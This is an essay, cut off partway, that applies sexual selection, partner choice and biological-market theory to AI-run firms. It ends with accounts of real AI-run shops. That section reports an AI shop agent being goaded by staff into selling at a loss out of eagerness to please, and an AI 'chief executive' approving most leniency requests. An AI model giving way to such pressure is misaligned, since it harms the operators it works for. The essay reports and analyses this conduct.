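# Partner choice and biological markets as analogues of sexual selection among AI firms

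## From mate choice to the choice of firms

Sexual selection is the part of evolution that works through mating. When animals can choose among several mates, their choices change how the species looks and behaves over many generations. Biologists have extended the idea to other kinds of partners, such as allies, helpers and members of other species, under the names partner choice, social selection and biological markets. In partner choice, a chooser accepts, keeps or leaves partners based on what they offer compared with the alternatives.

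The idea may also apply to AI-run firms, meaning companies in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whoever owns them. If many such firms compete hard, they might lose every trait that doesn't raise profit, or customers, investors and allied firms might preserve some of these traits by preferring the firms that have them.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described two forms the bad outcome might take. In one, people have copied their minds into computers, and these "uploads" buy more and more of their thinking from specialised modules, starting with arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their personal lives. An upload that insists on doing things for itself is like someone who knits their own cardigans, and it loses out to more efficient rivals. The result is a rich and complicated economy with possibly nobody conscious in it. In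 the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious, but humour, love, games and art no longer give a competitive advantage, and the fittest way of life is endless drudgery to maximise some measure of output.

He does not predict either of these. His aim is to undermine confidence that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good. He also separates two ways of losing, and both matter for firms. A type can die out, or it can carry on in undiminished numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks toward nothing. (A handful of charming firms in an economy of charmless ones would be a case of the latter.)

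### Why choosers prefer what they prefer

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, selection and inheritance. Individuals differ, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants resemble their parents. Sexual selection needs the same three things, but in *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind*, Ryan (2023) distinguishes the two by the selection step, with natural selection favouring variants that survive better and sexual selection favouring variants that mate more. Darwin proposed sexual selection to explain traits like the peacock's tail, which seemed to hinder survival. In 1860 he wrote that the sight of a peacock's feather made him sick. His theory covered armaments, which help an animal fight off rivals, and ornaments, which, unlike armaments, involve a chooser because they make the animal more attractive to the other sex.

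Ryan's own study animal, the túngara frog of the American tropics, shows how choosers can sustain a dangerous trait. The male's call consists of a whine, which is enough to attract a female, and up to seven added "chucks". A single chuck makes him about five times as attractive, both to females and to a bat that hunts frogs by listening for them. Every male can chuck, but males do so only when rivals are calling nearby. The chuck persists despite raising the risk of death because females go to the males that produce it.

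*Darwin Versus Wallace* (Davis and Arnocky, 2022) reviews biologists' four main accounts of why females care about chucks, or peahens about tails. In the direct-benefit account, the chooser gets something useful from the partner, such as food, protection or help with the young. In the indicator account, the trait reveals a quality that the chooser cannot see directly, such as health or good genes, and it is believable because a weak individual could not produce it. In the runaway account, which goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, offspring tend to inherit the preference and the preferred trait together, so each strengthens the other and the trait grows beyond what its usefulness can explain. In the sensory-bias account, the chooser's senses already respond to some stimulus for reasons unrelated to mating, and whoever supplies that stimulus is chosen, whether or not the chooser benefits.

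Biologists have disagreed over these accounts since the theory began. Darwin thought animals had a "taste for the beautiful" that need not track anything useful. Alfred Russel Wallace, who conceived of natural selection independently, held that showy traits were honest signs of vigour, and he later largely rejected female choice. The ornithologist Richard Prum sides with Darwin in *Aesthetic evolution by mate choice* (2012), arguing that preferences can evolve for arbitrarily attractive traits that bring the chooser no further benefit.

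Wallace's view has dominated evolutionary psychology, but its most popular version, choice for good genes, has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Ryan thinks such selection surely occurs but that its measured effect in nature is relatively small. The evidence is mixed even for the peacock. Davis and Arnocky cite studies in which males with more eyespots mated more and fathered larger, hardier young, and others in which eyespot number varied too little to explain who mated. The train also doesn't seem to slow the bird down much, which is a problem for the idea that it signals good genes by being a handicap. In *Explaining sex*, the biologist Joan Roughgarden (2025) goes further and rates the support for the claim that good genes drive burdensome ornaments as weak to nonexistent.

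Frogs also provide evidence for sensory bias. In an experiment that Ryan reports, females heard two calls with different numbers of chucks, and the researchers recorded which loudspeaker each female approached. The ratio between the two numbers explained 84 percent of the variation in how strongly females preferred the longer call, while the absolute difference explained 12 percent. In the same kind of test with bats, the figures were 74 and 8 percent. Bats use the calls to find prey, so this way of comparing calls probably belongs to brains in general and did not evolve for choosing a good mate. It also restrains the evolution of longer calls, because the longer the calls already are, the more a male has to add before a female notices any improvement.

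No single account has to hold for every species, and one trait can fit several accounts. But the accounts have different implications for firms. If customers prefer what benefits them directly, competition for customers will tend to preserve what is good for them. If their preferences work by runaway selection or sensory bias, competition could just as reliably preserve something that benefits nobody.

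### Partners who are not mates

Firms cannot undergo sexual selection in the strict sense. Janicke and Morrow (2019), in *Sexual selection*, define it as arising from competition for mating partners or for the fertilisation of their gametes, and firms have neither mates nor gametes.

In 1983, the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard described a wider concept, social selection. She defined it as a difference in reproductive success due to "differential success in social competition, whatever the resource at stake" (quoted in Ah-King, 2022, *The history of sexual selection research provides insights as to why females*). Sexual selection is the special case in which the resource is mates, but animals also compete for food, territory, rank and help with the young. Male reindeer, for example, owe their antlers to competition for mates, while females use theirs to compete for places to feed.

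Antlers are weapons, though, and social selection covers fighting as well as choosing. The baboons and other primates that Clutton-Brock and Huchard (2013) discuss in *Social competition and selection in males and females* are a closer match to firms. In species where females live in groups with several males, females often develop conspicuous swellings that grow as ovulation approaches. Sperm is hardly scarce in such a group. Clutton-Brock and Huchard argue that the females are most likely competing to attract males who will then protect them or their offspring. Mating is still involved, but the females are competing for a service.

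Lyon and Montgomerie (2012), in *Sexual selection is a form of social selection*, argue that interactions outside mating can also shape traits that would otherwise look like a handicap to survival. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2016), in *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality*, applies this to cooperation. He argues that when individuals pick the social partners who suit them best, they can select strongly for generosity and other prosocial traits. The choosers can be entirely selfish, and they do not have to be relatives, keep track of past favours or belong to groups that compete with other groups. His piece is a short commentary and offers no measurements, but if he is right, the mechanism requires very little of the choosers, which is part of its appeal for a market full of customers who have no plan to steer anything.

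A display can also reach several audiences. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, propose that costly cooperation evolves because it honestly signals an individual's quality as a mate, coalition partner or competitor. Runaway selection does not require mating either. Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022), in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, use "runaway" for any positive feedback between a trait and the choice of that trait.

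West-Eberhard and Roughgarden use "social selection" differently. For West-Eberhard, sexual selection is one kind of social selection. Roughgarden uses the term for a rival to sexual selection theory, in which females choose mates for the number of young a pair can raise and not for the father's genes. Clutton-Brock and Huchard would rather drop the classifications, because they see natural selection as a single process and the extra labels as needless complexity. They may well be right. The argument about firms doesn't depend on the label, since it requires only that other parties' choices affect who spreads.

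### Display among advanced minds

Bostrom considered whether signaling could save the things that his scenarios destroy. People dance, joke, write poetry and throw parties. Our Pleistocene ancestors did many of these things too, so modern comfort does not explain them. One explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals of qualities that are difficult to observe, such as bodily or mental fitness, wealth, or the quality of one's allies. If so, one might hope that play, or even conscious minds, would stay adaptive among technologically mature beings as reliable signs of other qualities, long after losing any direct use.

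He finds this hard to rule out but gives three reasons for doubt:

1. Much of the flamboyant display in nature is tied to sexual selection, and advanced life may reproduce asexually. Uploads would just copy themselves.
2. Auditing may replace display. Professional lenders already look at bank statements and certificates of ownership more than at designer suits and Rolex watches. A future auditor might inspect a client directly and certify what it finds, which would be as hard to fake as a display and much cheaper for anyone telling the truth.
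3. Many displays are worthless. His example is the potlatch of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of wealth in public. Future signals might resemble the nightingale's song, or they might resemble the croak of a toad.

The point about asexual reproduction is weaker than it looks because AI-run firms still depend on others choosing them. A new firm might be copied from an old one or started by a founder with some money, without any mate choice. But its customers can buy elsewhere, its investors can put their money elsewhere, and its allies can sign with someone else. A firm that none of them picks will shrink, however it was created.

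Bostrom's paper contains most of what this reply needs. A few sections later he writes that social institutions, laws and other people's attitudes help to determine which types flourish, and he extends "reproductive success" to include the spread of forms of organisation. But he uses this observation to argue that society would have to set those conditions deliberately, for instance through taxes and subsidies, and that only a world order with a single highest authority could keep doing so. Uncoordinated choice by customers would be a far less drastic remedy, if it worked.

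Partner choice among AI firms would work through the profit motive. If customers pay extra for a firm's good humour, good humour raises its profit, just as a male frog that adds chucks to his call has more offspring. The relevant traits don't lower costs or increase output. If they survive, it is because they bring in customers or capital.

Auditing threatens display only where choosers value the display solely as information. A bank, for example, values a borrower's watch only as evidence that the borrower can repay, so an audit can replace it. Someone who enjoys a witty assistant is not using the wit to estimate anything, and a certificate that the assistant is witty would be a poor substitute. Of the four accounts, auditing therefore undercuts the indicator account but leaves direct benefits and plain taste largely intact. It might even help choosers who care about something they cannot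 see, such as how a firm treats its workers. Consciousness is a harder case. If customers respond only to behaviour, and a firm's systems could behave the same way without being conscious, then customers are not selecting for conscious minds.

Many displays are worthless, and this remains a problem when the choosers are customers instead of mates. Choosers preserve the traits they select, so whether valuable or worthless traits survive depends on who is choosing.

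In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that even a society with nearly unlimited technology would not escape evolution, which requires only heritable traits and different rates of reproduction. The first AI system that can copy itself and hold its descendants to a stable design starts a lineage, and lineages then compete for finite resources. But he thinks the competition need not be hostile, and that sexual selection might favour lineages with great artistic taste or great benevolence. He raises this possibility in a single sentence and proposes no mechanism. The objection that copying systems have no mates applies if he means sexual selection literally, but not if he means partner choice. Even then, the choosers would presumably be other superintelligences, who would judge taste and benevolence by their own standards.

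### What the argument needs

For choosers to keep humanly attractive traits alive among AI-run firms, at least five things have to be true:

1. Firms differ in the traits that people care about.
2. Those traits persist as a firm grows, and carry over to whatever copies it or imitates it.
3. Choosers can compare firms and switch between them.
4. The choosers have buying power, meaning that they direct a substantial share of all spending and investment.
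5. Their preferences remain human.

The first two conditions are again variation and inheritance, and for software they conflict. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to make copying almost perfect, which would help persistence, but a market of identical copies would give choosers nothing to choose between. He also expects learning, growth and the recombination of modules to keep producing new variants, which would restore variety at the expense of some persistence. The third condition allows choice to have an effect, since a customer who cannot leave, or cannot tell two firms apart, exerts no selection on either.

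Bostrom is more pessimistic about what human preferences and buying power can protect. He gives three reasons why people who value play and consciousness might not be able to preserve them by spending their own money. Property rights might fail, so that powerful agents without these values take the money by force or through favourable laws. Values might change from one generation to the next. Finally, the survival of a good way of life into the far future is a public good, so even if a million people want it, each sees that their own contribution makes no difference and spends the money on something else.

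That free-rider problem limits what even rich and thoroughly human choosers can do. The selfish choice Nesse describes rewards partners for what they give the chooser, so it could plausibly sustain a firm's warmth toward its own customers. It gives much less support to a trait that mostly benefits strangers or people not yet born.

The condition about human preferences can also fail without anybody noticing, because selection by choosers does not depend on it. If software agents buy on people's behalf, or firms come to sell mostly to one another, firms can still differ, traits can still persist, and buyers can still compare, switch and spend. But what these buyers reward may move away from what people want, even if people themselves do not change. Such preference drift would leave selection as strong as before but change which traits it favors.

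## How choosing among partners changes the partners

Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, compared the pairs that form in nature with trade between two classes of people, such as employers and employees. Each class has something the other wants. Flowering plants, for example, provide nectar to bees, and the bees carry the plants' pollen. Biologists call whatever the two sides exchange a commodity, even when it is a service.

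Noë and Hammerstein limit the theory to exchanges that meet two conditions. First, rivals compete for a partner by outbidding each other (offering more of what the chooser prefers) rather than by fighting. Second, nobody can take the commodity by force, so the partner has to consent. Ordinary commerce meets both conditions fairly well, at least while property rights hold.

They invented a fable to show how such a market could shape a body, and Bowles and Hammerstein retell it in *Does Market Theory Apply to Biology?* A snake, the boa "constructor", builds a nest mound in the open desert. She can protect her eggs from predators but not from the sun. A shadowbird has a fan-like tail that casts shade, and if the snake lets her, the bird lays her own eggs in the nest and shades both clutches. A longer tail is better for the snake, but the burden of growing it falls on the bird, and a shorter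 one would be enough for her own eggs. When birds are scarce, the snake has to accept almost any tail. When birds are plentiful, she can turn away those with short tails, and over the generations the birds' tails become exaggerated, much like a peacock's, although snakes and birds never mate.

In the formal model, likewise, members of class A offer something of fixed value (the snake's protection), while members of class B can offer more or less (the bird's shade). If the Bs sufficiently outnumber the As, and an A can easily sample several offers, the As' choosiness selects for Bs that offer a lot. If sampling is difficult, this outcome may still be stable, but so is another, in which the As accept nearly anyone and the Bs offer little. Neither side can easily change this alone. An A that became choosy would spend effort inspecting equally poor offers, and a B that became generous would give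 more without attracting anyone, because no A is comparing offers.

The same choosers and partners can end up in a good market or a bad one, and which one may depend on where they start. If customers stopped comparing AI-run firms, the market might not recover even if every customer wanted better firms.

Within an animal's lifetime, supply and demand also change how much it must give a partner in exchange. *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?* (Noë 2016) describes a "baby market" among baboons. Females badly want to handle other females' newborns, and they usually have to groom the mother first. Peter Henzi and Louise Barrett expected the amount of grooming to depend on how many newborns the group had. Among chacma baboons in South Africa, they found that females needed to groom less for access to an infant when the group had more of them. Females who ranked below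 the mother had to groom for longer.

Mothers often shield the infant and present a fresh body part to groom, which Noë takes as a hint that they are bargaining for more grooming and not merely being calmed by it. He claims only that the theory predicts the direction in which exchange rates move, and he doubts that anyone could predict the exact rates.

### Choosing instead of punishing

Early models of cooperation asked what would stop one of two paired individuals from cheating the other. The standard game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round a player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, players in these models could not switch partners, which favoured strategies that rely on sanctions. The best known is tit for tat, which cooperates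 with a partner who cooperates and cheats one who cheats.

Noë calls this partner control. It works through refusal to cooperate, harassment or punishment in response to what one particular partner has done. Partner choice is a harder test, because a partner can leave the chooser better off than before and still lose to a rival who offers more. For firms, partner control corresponds to complaints, refunds and lawsuits, which may keep a firm from cheating its customers. Partner choice can push the firm to do better than it must to avoid complaints.

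According to Noë, most of the early evidence for partner control in animals did not hold up under scrutiny, and nobody published a convincing animal example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma until 2008. He helped found the competing theory, which is a reason to give his account somewhat less weight. Hammerstein and Noë are more conciliatory in *Biological trade and markets* (2016), where they treat partner choice as an extension of partner control, because a partner who leaves also inflicts a loss.

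But *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) points out that partners have less power to discipline each other when they can leave and find someone new, because a cheat who expects retaliation can also leave.

### How choosiness and cooperation rise together

In the shadowbird fable, one side chooses and the other side changes. In 2008 the mathematical biologist John McNamara and colleagues published a model in *Nature* in which everyone is both a chooser and a candidate. The University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* and Yam, in *Choosiness for Cooperation*, describe how it runs:

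1. Each individual has two traits that stay fixed for life. Its cooperativeness is the effort it puts into producing benefits for its partner. Its choosiness is the least cooperativeness that it will accept from a partner.
2. Individuals pair up and play a round of a game in which each does best by leaving the hard work to the other.
3. If both partners meet each other's minimum, they stay together for another round. If either falls short, the pair breaks up.
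4. Individuals whose pair has broken up bear a cost and get a new partner at random.
5. Over many generations, natural selection favours the individuals whose traits earned them the most.

Suppose that hardly anyone cooperates at the start, but individuals differ a little, so one that drops a lazy partner may find a better one. Leaving is worthwhile if *g* × *R* is greater than *c*, where *g* is the extra benefit expected from a new partner in each round, *R* is the number of rounds left, and *c* is the benefit lost by searching. If *g* is 1 and *c* is 5, an individual should leave with ten rounds left but stay with three.

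Once some individuals are choosy, a lazy one keeps losing partners, and having to find new ones puts it at a disadvantage. Effort that used to benefit only the partner now also benefits the one who makes it. As good partners become more common, individuals gain more by being demanding, so choosiness and cooperativeness increase together, and cooperation can evolve in a population that began with almost none.

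Choosiness needs time and lasting variation among partners. The extra benefit has to add up over enough rounds to outweigh the effort of searching, which is why the mechanism suits long-lived animals like humans. If all partners were alike, searching would only waste effort, and selection could remove choosiness. McNamara and Leimar (2010), in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, argue that biologists often ignore differences between individuals when they apply game theory, although even small differences can change the nature of the game. For choosiness to last, something has to keep producing worse partners, as mutation can in animals.

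Partner choice can sustain cooperation even when only some individuals are choosy. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports simulations in which individuals could help others according to their record of helping. Some accepted random partners, while others preferred partners with a good record. Both types persisted, with the choosy ones making up about half of the population, and the average level of cooperation was about 88 percent. If something similar held for customers, firms could still treat customers well even if many of them never compared firms. That is very uncertain, since the simulated choosers could easily consult a reliable record.

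*Why cooperation is not running away*, a 2019 paper by Geoffroy, Baumard and André, addresses what stops cooperation from rising indefinitely. Its main point is that choosers who adjust their demands can create selection against inefficient cooperation. The reviewer who recommended the paper for PCI Evol Biol, a peer-review service for preprints, endorses this point and notes that cooperative types spend more of their time in partnerships, while uncooperative types spend more of theirs unattached. A chooser who leaves a partner therefore meets candidates who are less cooperative, on average, than the population as a whole.

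### What monkeys and fish do

Cécile Fruteau and colleagues tested the effect of changing supply among wild vervet monkeys, whose grooming mostly goes up the hierarchy. In Noë's account, they first enabled one low-ranking female to provide food for her whole group by opening a container of apple pieces. The ratio of grooming she received to grooming she gave rose sharply. When they gave a second low-ranking female the same ability, the first provider's ratio dropped within a few trials to roughly half-way back to where it had started, about what one would expect if the group now divided its extra grooming between two suppliers.

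The experiment also met the condition about consent, because the higher-ranking monkeys could not get the food by force. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a parrot study inspired by the vervet work, explains that these monkeys could have eaten most of the food once a container was open. But the trained females refused to open one while any higher-ranking animal was within about ten metres, and one by one the dominant monkeys learned to keep their distance.

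Redouan Bshary's work on cleaner fish compares clients that can switch cleaners with clients that cannot. The cleaner wrasse keeps a small territory on a reef, where other fish, its clients, come to get rid of their parasites. A single cleaner can have more than 2,000 interactions a day. Its interests partly conflict with its clients' because it would rather eat their mucus, scales and skin than the parasites. Some clients, called residents, have only one cleaning station in their range. Others, called floaters, can reach several, and they return only to cleaners that don't keep them waiting or bite them.

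When a resident and a floater arrive together, the cleaner always serves the floater first. Bshary found that floaters also got longer service and fewer bites than residents of the same size, so cleaners don't favour floaters only because they are bigger on average and presumably carry more parasites.

This is good evidence that client choice affects how cleaner fish treat their clients, but choice did not make the cleaners kinder in general. The same fish serves one client well and bites another, depending on which can go elsewhere. An AI-run firm that could predict which customers were likely to leave might also treat them better than the rest, probably with more precision. Customers who compared offers would then protect only themselves.

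The monkeys and the fish also adjusted their behaviour within their own lifetimes, which is not the same as a trait evolving. Bshary and Noë introduced the term "market selection" for the evolution of traits through partner choice outside mating. Noë concedes that market selection will often be weak or unnoticeable, even in species that react strongly to supply and demand.

Hammerstein and Noë's best example of partner choice changing the partners is the lazuli bunting, a songbird. Some yearling males are nearly as blue as adults, and others are almost as dull brown as females. Adult males with good territories attack bright yearlings but let the dullest ones settle next to them. The dull yearling can then attract a female to this good habitat. The adult mates with her too, so both males father some of the young that the yearling helps to raise. The trait that suits the choosers thus spreads,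 in this case dull plumage that makes a yearling look like a harmless neighbour, even though females prefer bright males.

Partner choice can also cause partners to lose abilities. Hammerstein and Noë discuss a model by Wyatt and colleagues in which plants trade carbon for phosphorus from soil fungi. Selection maintains the trade only if each trader faces enough competitors of its own kind. In the model, fungi that could originally gather their own carbon would probably lose that ability as they competed to trade with the plants. A firm that specialised in pleasing its customers might likewise become unable to do without them.

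### Competing to look generous

When people choose partners, they care about generosity as well as goods. In 1998 the biologist Gilbert Roberts named the resulting contest competitive altruism. As Hammerstein and Noë describe it, individuals want a reputation as the "best Samaritan" on the block, because being a good one may not win them a partner. The chooser doesn't have to return the helper's past kindness. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that a place in a mutually productive relationship can itself make up for what the helper gave up.

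In *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (2013), the psychologist Pat Barclay says that a partner's market value depends on the benefits it is able and willing to confer. Choosers judge a partner's generosity relative to that of the available rivals, so people may help where nobody needs help, give strategically, or attack and suppress the helpfulness of others. A firm could likewise improve its relative standing by making a kinder competitor look bad, which would not benefit its customers.

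A partner can also be able to help but unwilling to. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) had people choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness, in a version of a game where one player decides how to divide some money. Choosers typically took the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change. This is moderately encouraging for the survival of attractive traits, because it suggests that choosers will accept a somewhat less capable partner in return for better treatment.

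*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes an experiment in which Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested whether people give more when giving can win them a partner. Pairs of adults played a game in which each could donate between 0 and 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the donations before paying them out to the pair. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. In two conditions, chance decided which one, and the newcomer knew what the players had donated in only one of these. In another condition, the newcomer chose. People gave more when the newcomer could choose than when others only observed their giving, so concern about being watched cannot explain the whole effect.

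Not every study finds this. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports an experiment in which people spent no more on helping or punishing when others could choose them than when others could only see what they did. The paper suggests this may be because the winner depended on a new partner who was free to send nothing, whereas in Barclay and Willer's experiment whoever won the partner started the next game with fresh money. This would fit the theory, since nobody should pay much to win a place that may be worth nothing, but it is an explanation after the fact.

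*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* reports that participants who could pass on messages about one another cooperated more when they might be chosen as a partner. Cooperators also sent more honest messages than defectors did. Partner choice therefore probably does make people more generous, but the effect seems to depend on how much they could gain from being generous.

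### Where choice loses its grip

Searching for a new partner takes time and energy, and for many animals it raises the risk of meeting a predator. When this makes switching not worthwhile for either partner, but both still benefit from cooperating, Noë says that the two are in effect condemned to deal with each other. Partner control then takes over from partner choice, and the quality of other potential partners makes little difference.

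Cheap searching is not enough if there is little to find. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, ask why nobody has demonstrated partner choice in animals that hunt together. They propose that hunters need prey as well as a partner, so they seldom have several opportunities to compare. To test the idea, they simulated 100 individuals moving among patches of food. An individual that invests *x* in cooperation, on a patch where the others invest *y* on average, earns

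*F*(*n*) × (5*x* + 5*y* − *x*²/2)

Here *F*(*n*) is a crowding factor, which equals 1 when the patch holds the ideal number of individuals and falls as the number moves away from that ideal. At the ideal number, two partners that both invest 5 earn 37.5 each, and two that both invest 10 earn 50 each. But an individual that invests 5 while its partner invests 10 earns 62.5, so without partner choice everyone ends up investing 5.

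Individuals in the simulation could move between patches without penalty and could take into account how cooperative each patch's occupants had been. Even so, when the ideal group size was two, investment rose above the selfish level only if there were at least 50 patches, one for every two individuals. With fewer patches, every group was already too crowded, so nobody gained by attracting more members. When the ideal group size was three or more, investment never rose above the selfish level.

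A customer who wants a ready-made service is better placed than these hunters, because each firm is itself an opportunity. Firms that need both an ally and a scarce resource to exploit together may be in the hunters' position.

Partner choice also works only on traits that choosers can detect. Male fruit flies' seminal fluid contains a toxic protein that shortens the female's life but helps the male father more of her offspring. Hammerstein and Noë write that the mating market could in principle force males to be less toxic, but that females would need to test for the toxin before mating.

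Some species have ways around this problem. Soya beans and other legumes let in large numbers of soil bacteria that can supply them with nitrogen, then cut off those that do not. Experimenters have shown this by keeping the bacteria in an atmosphere without nitrogen, so they had none to provide. But the plant has already fed its bad partners by the time it drops them.

The bobtail squid tests its partners before letting them in. It houses glowing bacteria in an organ that hides its silhouette from below, but such bacteria make up less than 0.1 percent of those in the surrounding water. The squid protects the organ's entrance with an antibacterial poison, and the reaction that lets the glowing bacteria withstand the poison almost inevitably produces light. Noë reports that theorists have compared this with a job contract that charges new employees an entrance fee, which deters weak workers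 but not skilled ones, who soon earn it back.

A costly signal can serve a similar purpose if faking it costs more than sending it honestly. In Bowles and Hammerstein's derivation, a longer tail brings a male more offspring, at a cost that depends on his condition. If a healthy male does best with a long tail, the extra offspring must be worth at least what the extra length costs him. If a sickly male does best with a short tail, the same number of extra offspring must be worth no more than the extra length would cost him. The extra length must therefore cost the sickly male at least as much as it costs the healthy one.

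The tail can work as a signal without being useful in itself. The economist Michael Spence built a similar model of education, in which schooling adds nothing to productivity but employers pay more for it because talented people find it easier to stay in school. An AI system's warm manner would be a poor signal that the firm treats its customers well if a firm that treated them badly could produce it just as easily.

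Even visible generosity may not come from the disposition that choosers hope for. *Kill them with kindness* (Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) describes an online survey of 103 women, in which those who reported more competitive altruism tended to score higher on Machiavellianism and lower on agreeableness. This is preliminary, self-reported evidence from a small sample. A customer who only wants good service might not care about a firm's motive, but someone who relies on the firm to behave well when nobody is looking probably should.

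### What human markets add

Noë thinks the useful comparisons between biological and human markets are with face-to-face trade, and that it makes little sense to include global share trading, where computer algorithms decide within nanoseconds. Some markets among AI-run firms could look a lot like global share trading. The general logic of outbidding may still apply in those markets, but the evidence from monkeys and fish is a weaker guide to how well it works there.

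Contracts are the most obvious difference between economic models and biological markets. Bowles and Hammerstein explain that standard economic models assume complete contracts, which cover everything the traders care about and cost nothing to enforce. Animals have no courts, so a bargain holds only if keeping it is in each side's interest. A few exchanges in nature come close to a complete contract. A bumblebee, for example, can hardly reach a flower's nectar without picking up pollen.

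Human contracts fall well short of that ideal too. Bowles and Hammerstein ask why unemployed workers don't win jobs by promising to work harder for the same wage. They answer that an employer cannot enforce the promise. They see the same puzzle in fruit flies, where sperm is also in excess supply, yet females get nothing else in return for their eggs.

An oversupply of partners gives choosers less power than one might expect. If thousands of AI-run firms compete for customers, they may compete on price and speed, which anyone can check, while their promises of honesty have little influence on customers' choices. To the extent that courts can enforce such promises, human customers could select for traits that fish cannot.

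Money is another difference, although Noë thinks it is one of degree. Monkeys exchange grooming for food, tolerance, support in fights and access to infants, so grooming works somewhat like a currency, but they cannot save it up as people save money. Because any firm will accept money from anyone, customers with nothing else in common can all reward the same trait, and those who have accumulated more money can reward it more.

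Firms limit partner choice. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying on the open market has costs, and that inside a firm a coordinator's decisions replace market exchange. Noë compares this with organisms that inherit their microbial partners from their parents instead of recruiting them from the environment. Host and microbe then share a fate, much like the parts of a single organism. If an AI-run firm starts to produce in-house what it used to buy, outside suppliers no longer compete for that business. Customers can still leave the firm, but they will find it hard to reward one part of it, such as a considerate support system, without rewarding the rest.

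## Whether AI-run firms can evolve by being chosen

Customers enrich the firms they choose, but their choices change what firms are like in the long run only if the traits they reward persist in those firms and spread to others. The best-documented AI-run firms are still a few small shops, but they give some idea of which traits might persist and who decides which ones spread.

### The first AI-run shops

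In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, Claudius chose the products, set the prices, managed the stock and responded to customer feedback, while Andon Labs handled the physical inventory. Under its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

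Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop lost money and how staff goaded Claudius, the AI agent running it, into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a second phase, Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, switched to newer models, updated the instructions, and added software that kept track of customers and showed what each item had cost. They also added a second agent to act as Claudius's chief executive. Loss-making weeks then largely disappeared.

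The chief executive probably deserves little of the credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

People still did a lot of the work. Claudius could compare suppliers, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay them, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree, until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures.

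Andon Labs let an agent make more of the decisions at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna has made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

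It is unclear whether the shop makes money. When KTVU visited, less than two weeks after the opening, the founders thought a profit within three months was unlikely. But *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes one of them, Axel Backlund, saying on 22 April that Luna was already profitable. A few weeks of trading by a shop that had just been on television would be weak evidence either way.

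Fortune (2026) reported that by June Andon Labs was running full stores and cafés with no human "decision-makers". A lead agent served as chief executive, and other agents handled procurement, logistics and customer communication. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

The description "no human decision-makers" is generous, though. The founders signed Andon Market's lease and explained the instructions to Luna, as Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026).

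Anthropic gave Claudius branches in New York and London because employees there felt left out. This may be the closest an AI-run firm has come to multiplying because customers wanted it to, although Anthropic made the decision.

### What a firm passes on

An AI-run firm's traits could lie in its model, its instructions, its tools, its charter or its reputation. Instructions are text, so a new branch can have an exact copy in seconds, but a manager can rewrite them just as quickly. Models are also easy to pass on, but rivals can often rent the same one, so a model may do little to set a firm apart. A charter states what the firm is for and is harder to change. A reputation lasts as long as the firm keeps its name, and a new branch can use it, but an imitator has to earn its own.

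Claudius's shop changed its model, tools and instructions, but the agent was still so eager to please that staff could exploit it. Anthropic suspects that this eagerness came from training the models to be helpful, which the old and new versions shared. A trait can therefore persist when most of a firm's parts are replaced, if it comes from something the old and new parts have in common. But customers who reward a shop for such a trait may have little influence on whether the developer trains it into the next model.

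Firms can multiply by growing, opening copies of themselves, or being imitated by rivals. They can also be forked, which means someone copies a firm and changes the copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich regard growth without distinct acts of reproduction, such as that of empires, as a marginal case of natural selection. The firm also may not be the right unit to count. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that evolution in AI copies particular traits and patterns in a model's weights, not whole models. Likewise, a good refund policy could spread through an industry after the firm that invented it went bankrupt.

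### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. For firms, it can be written as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

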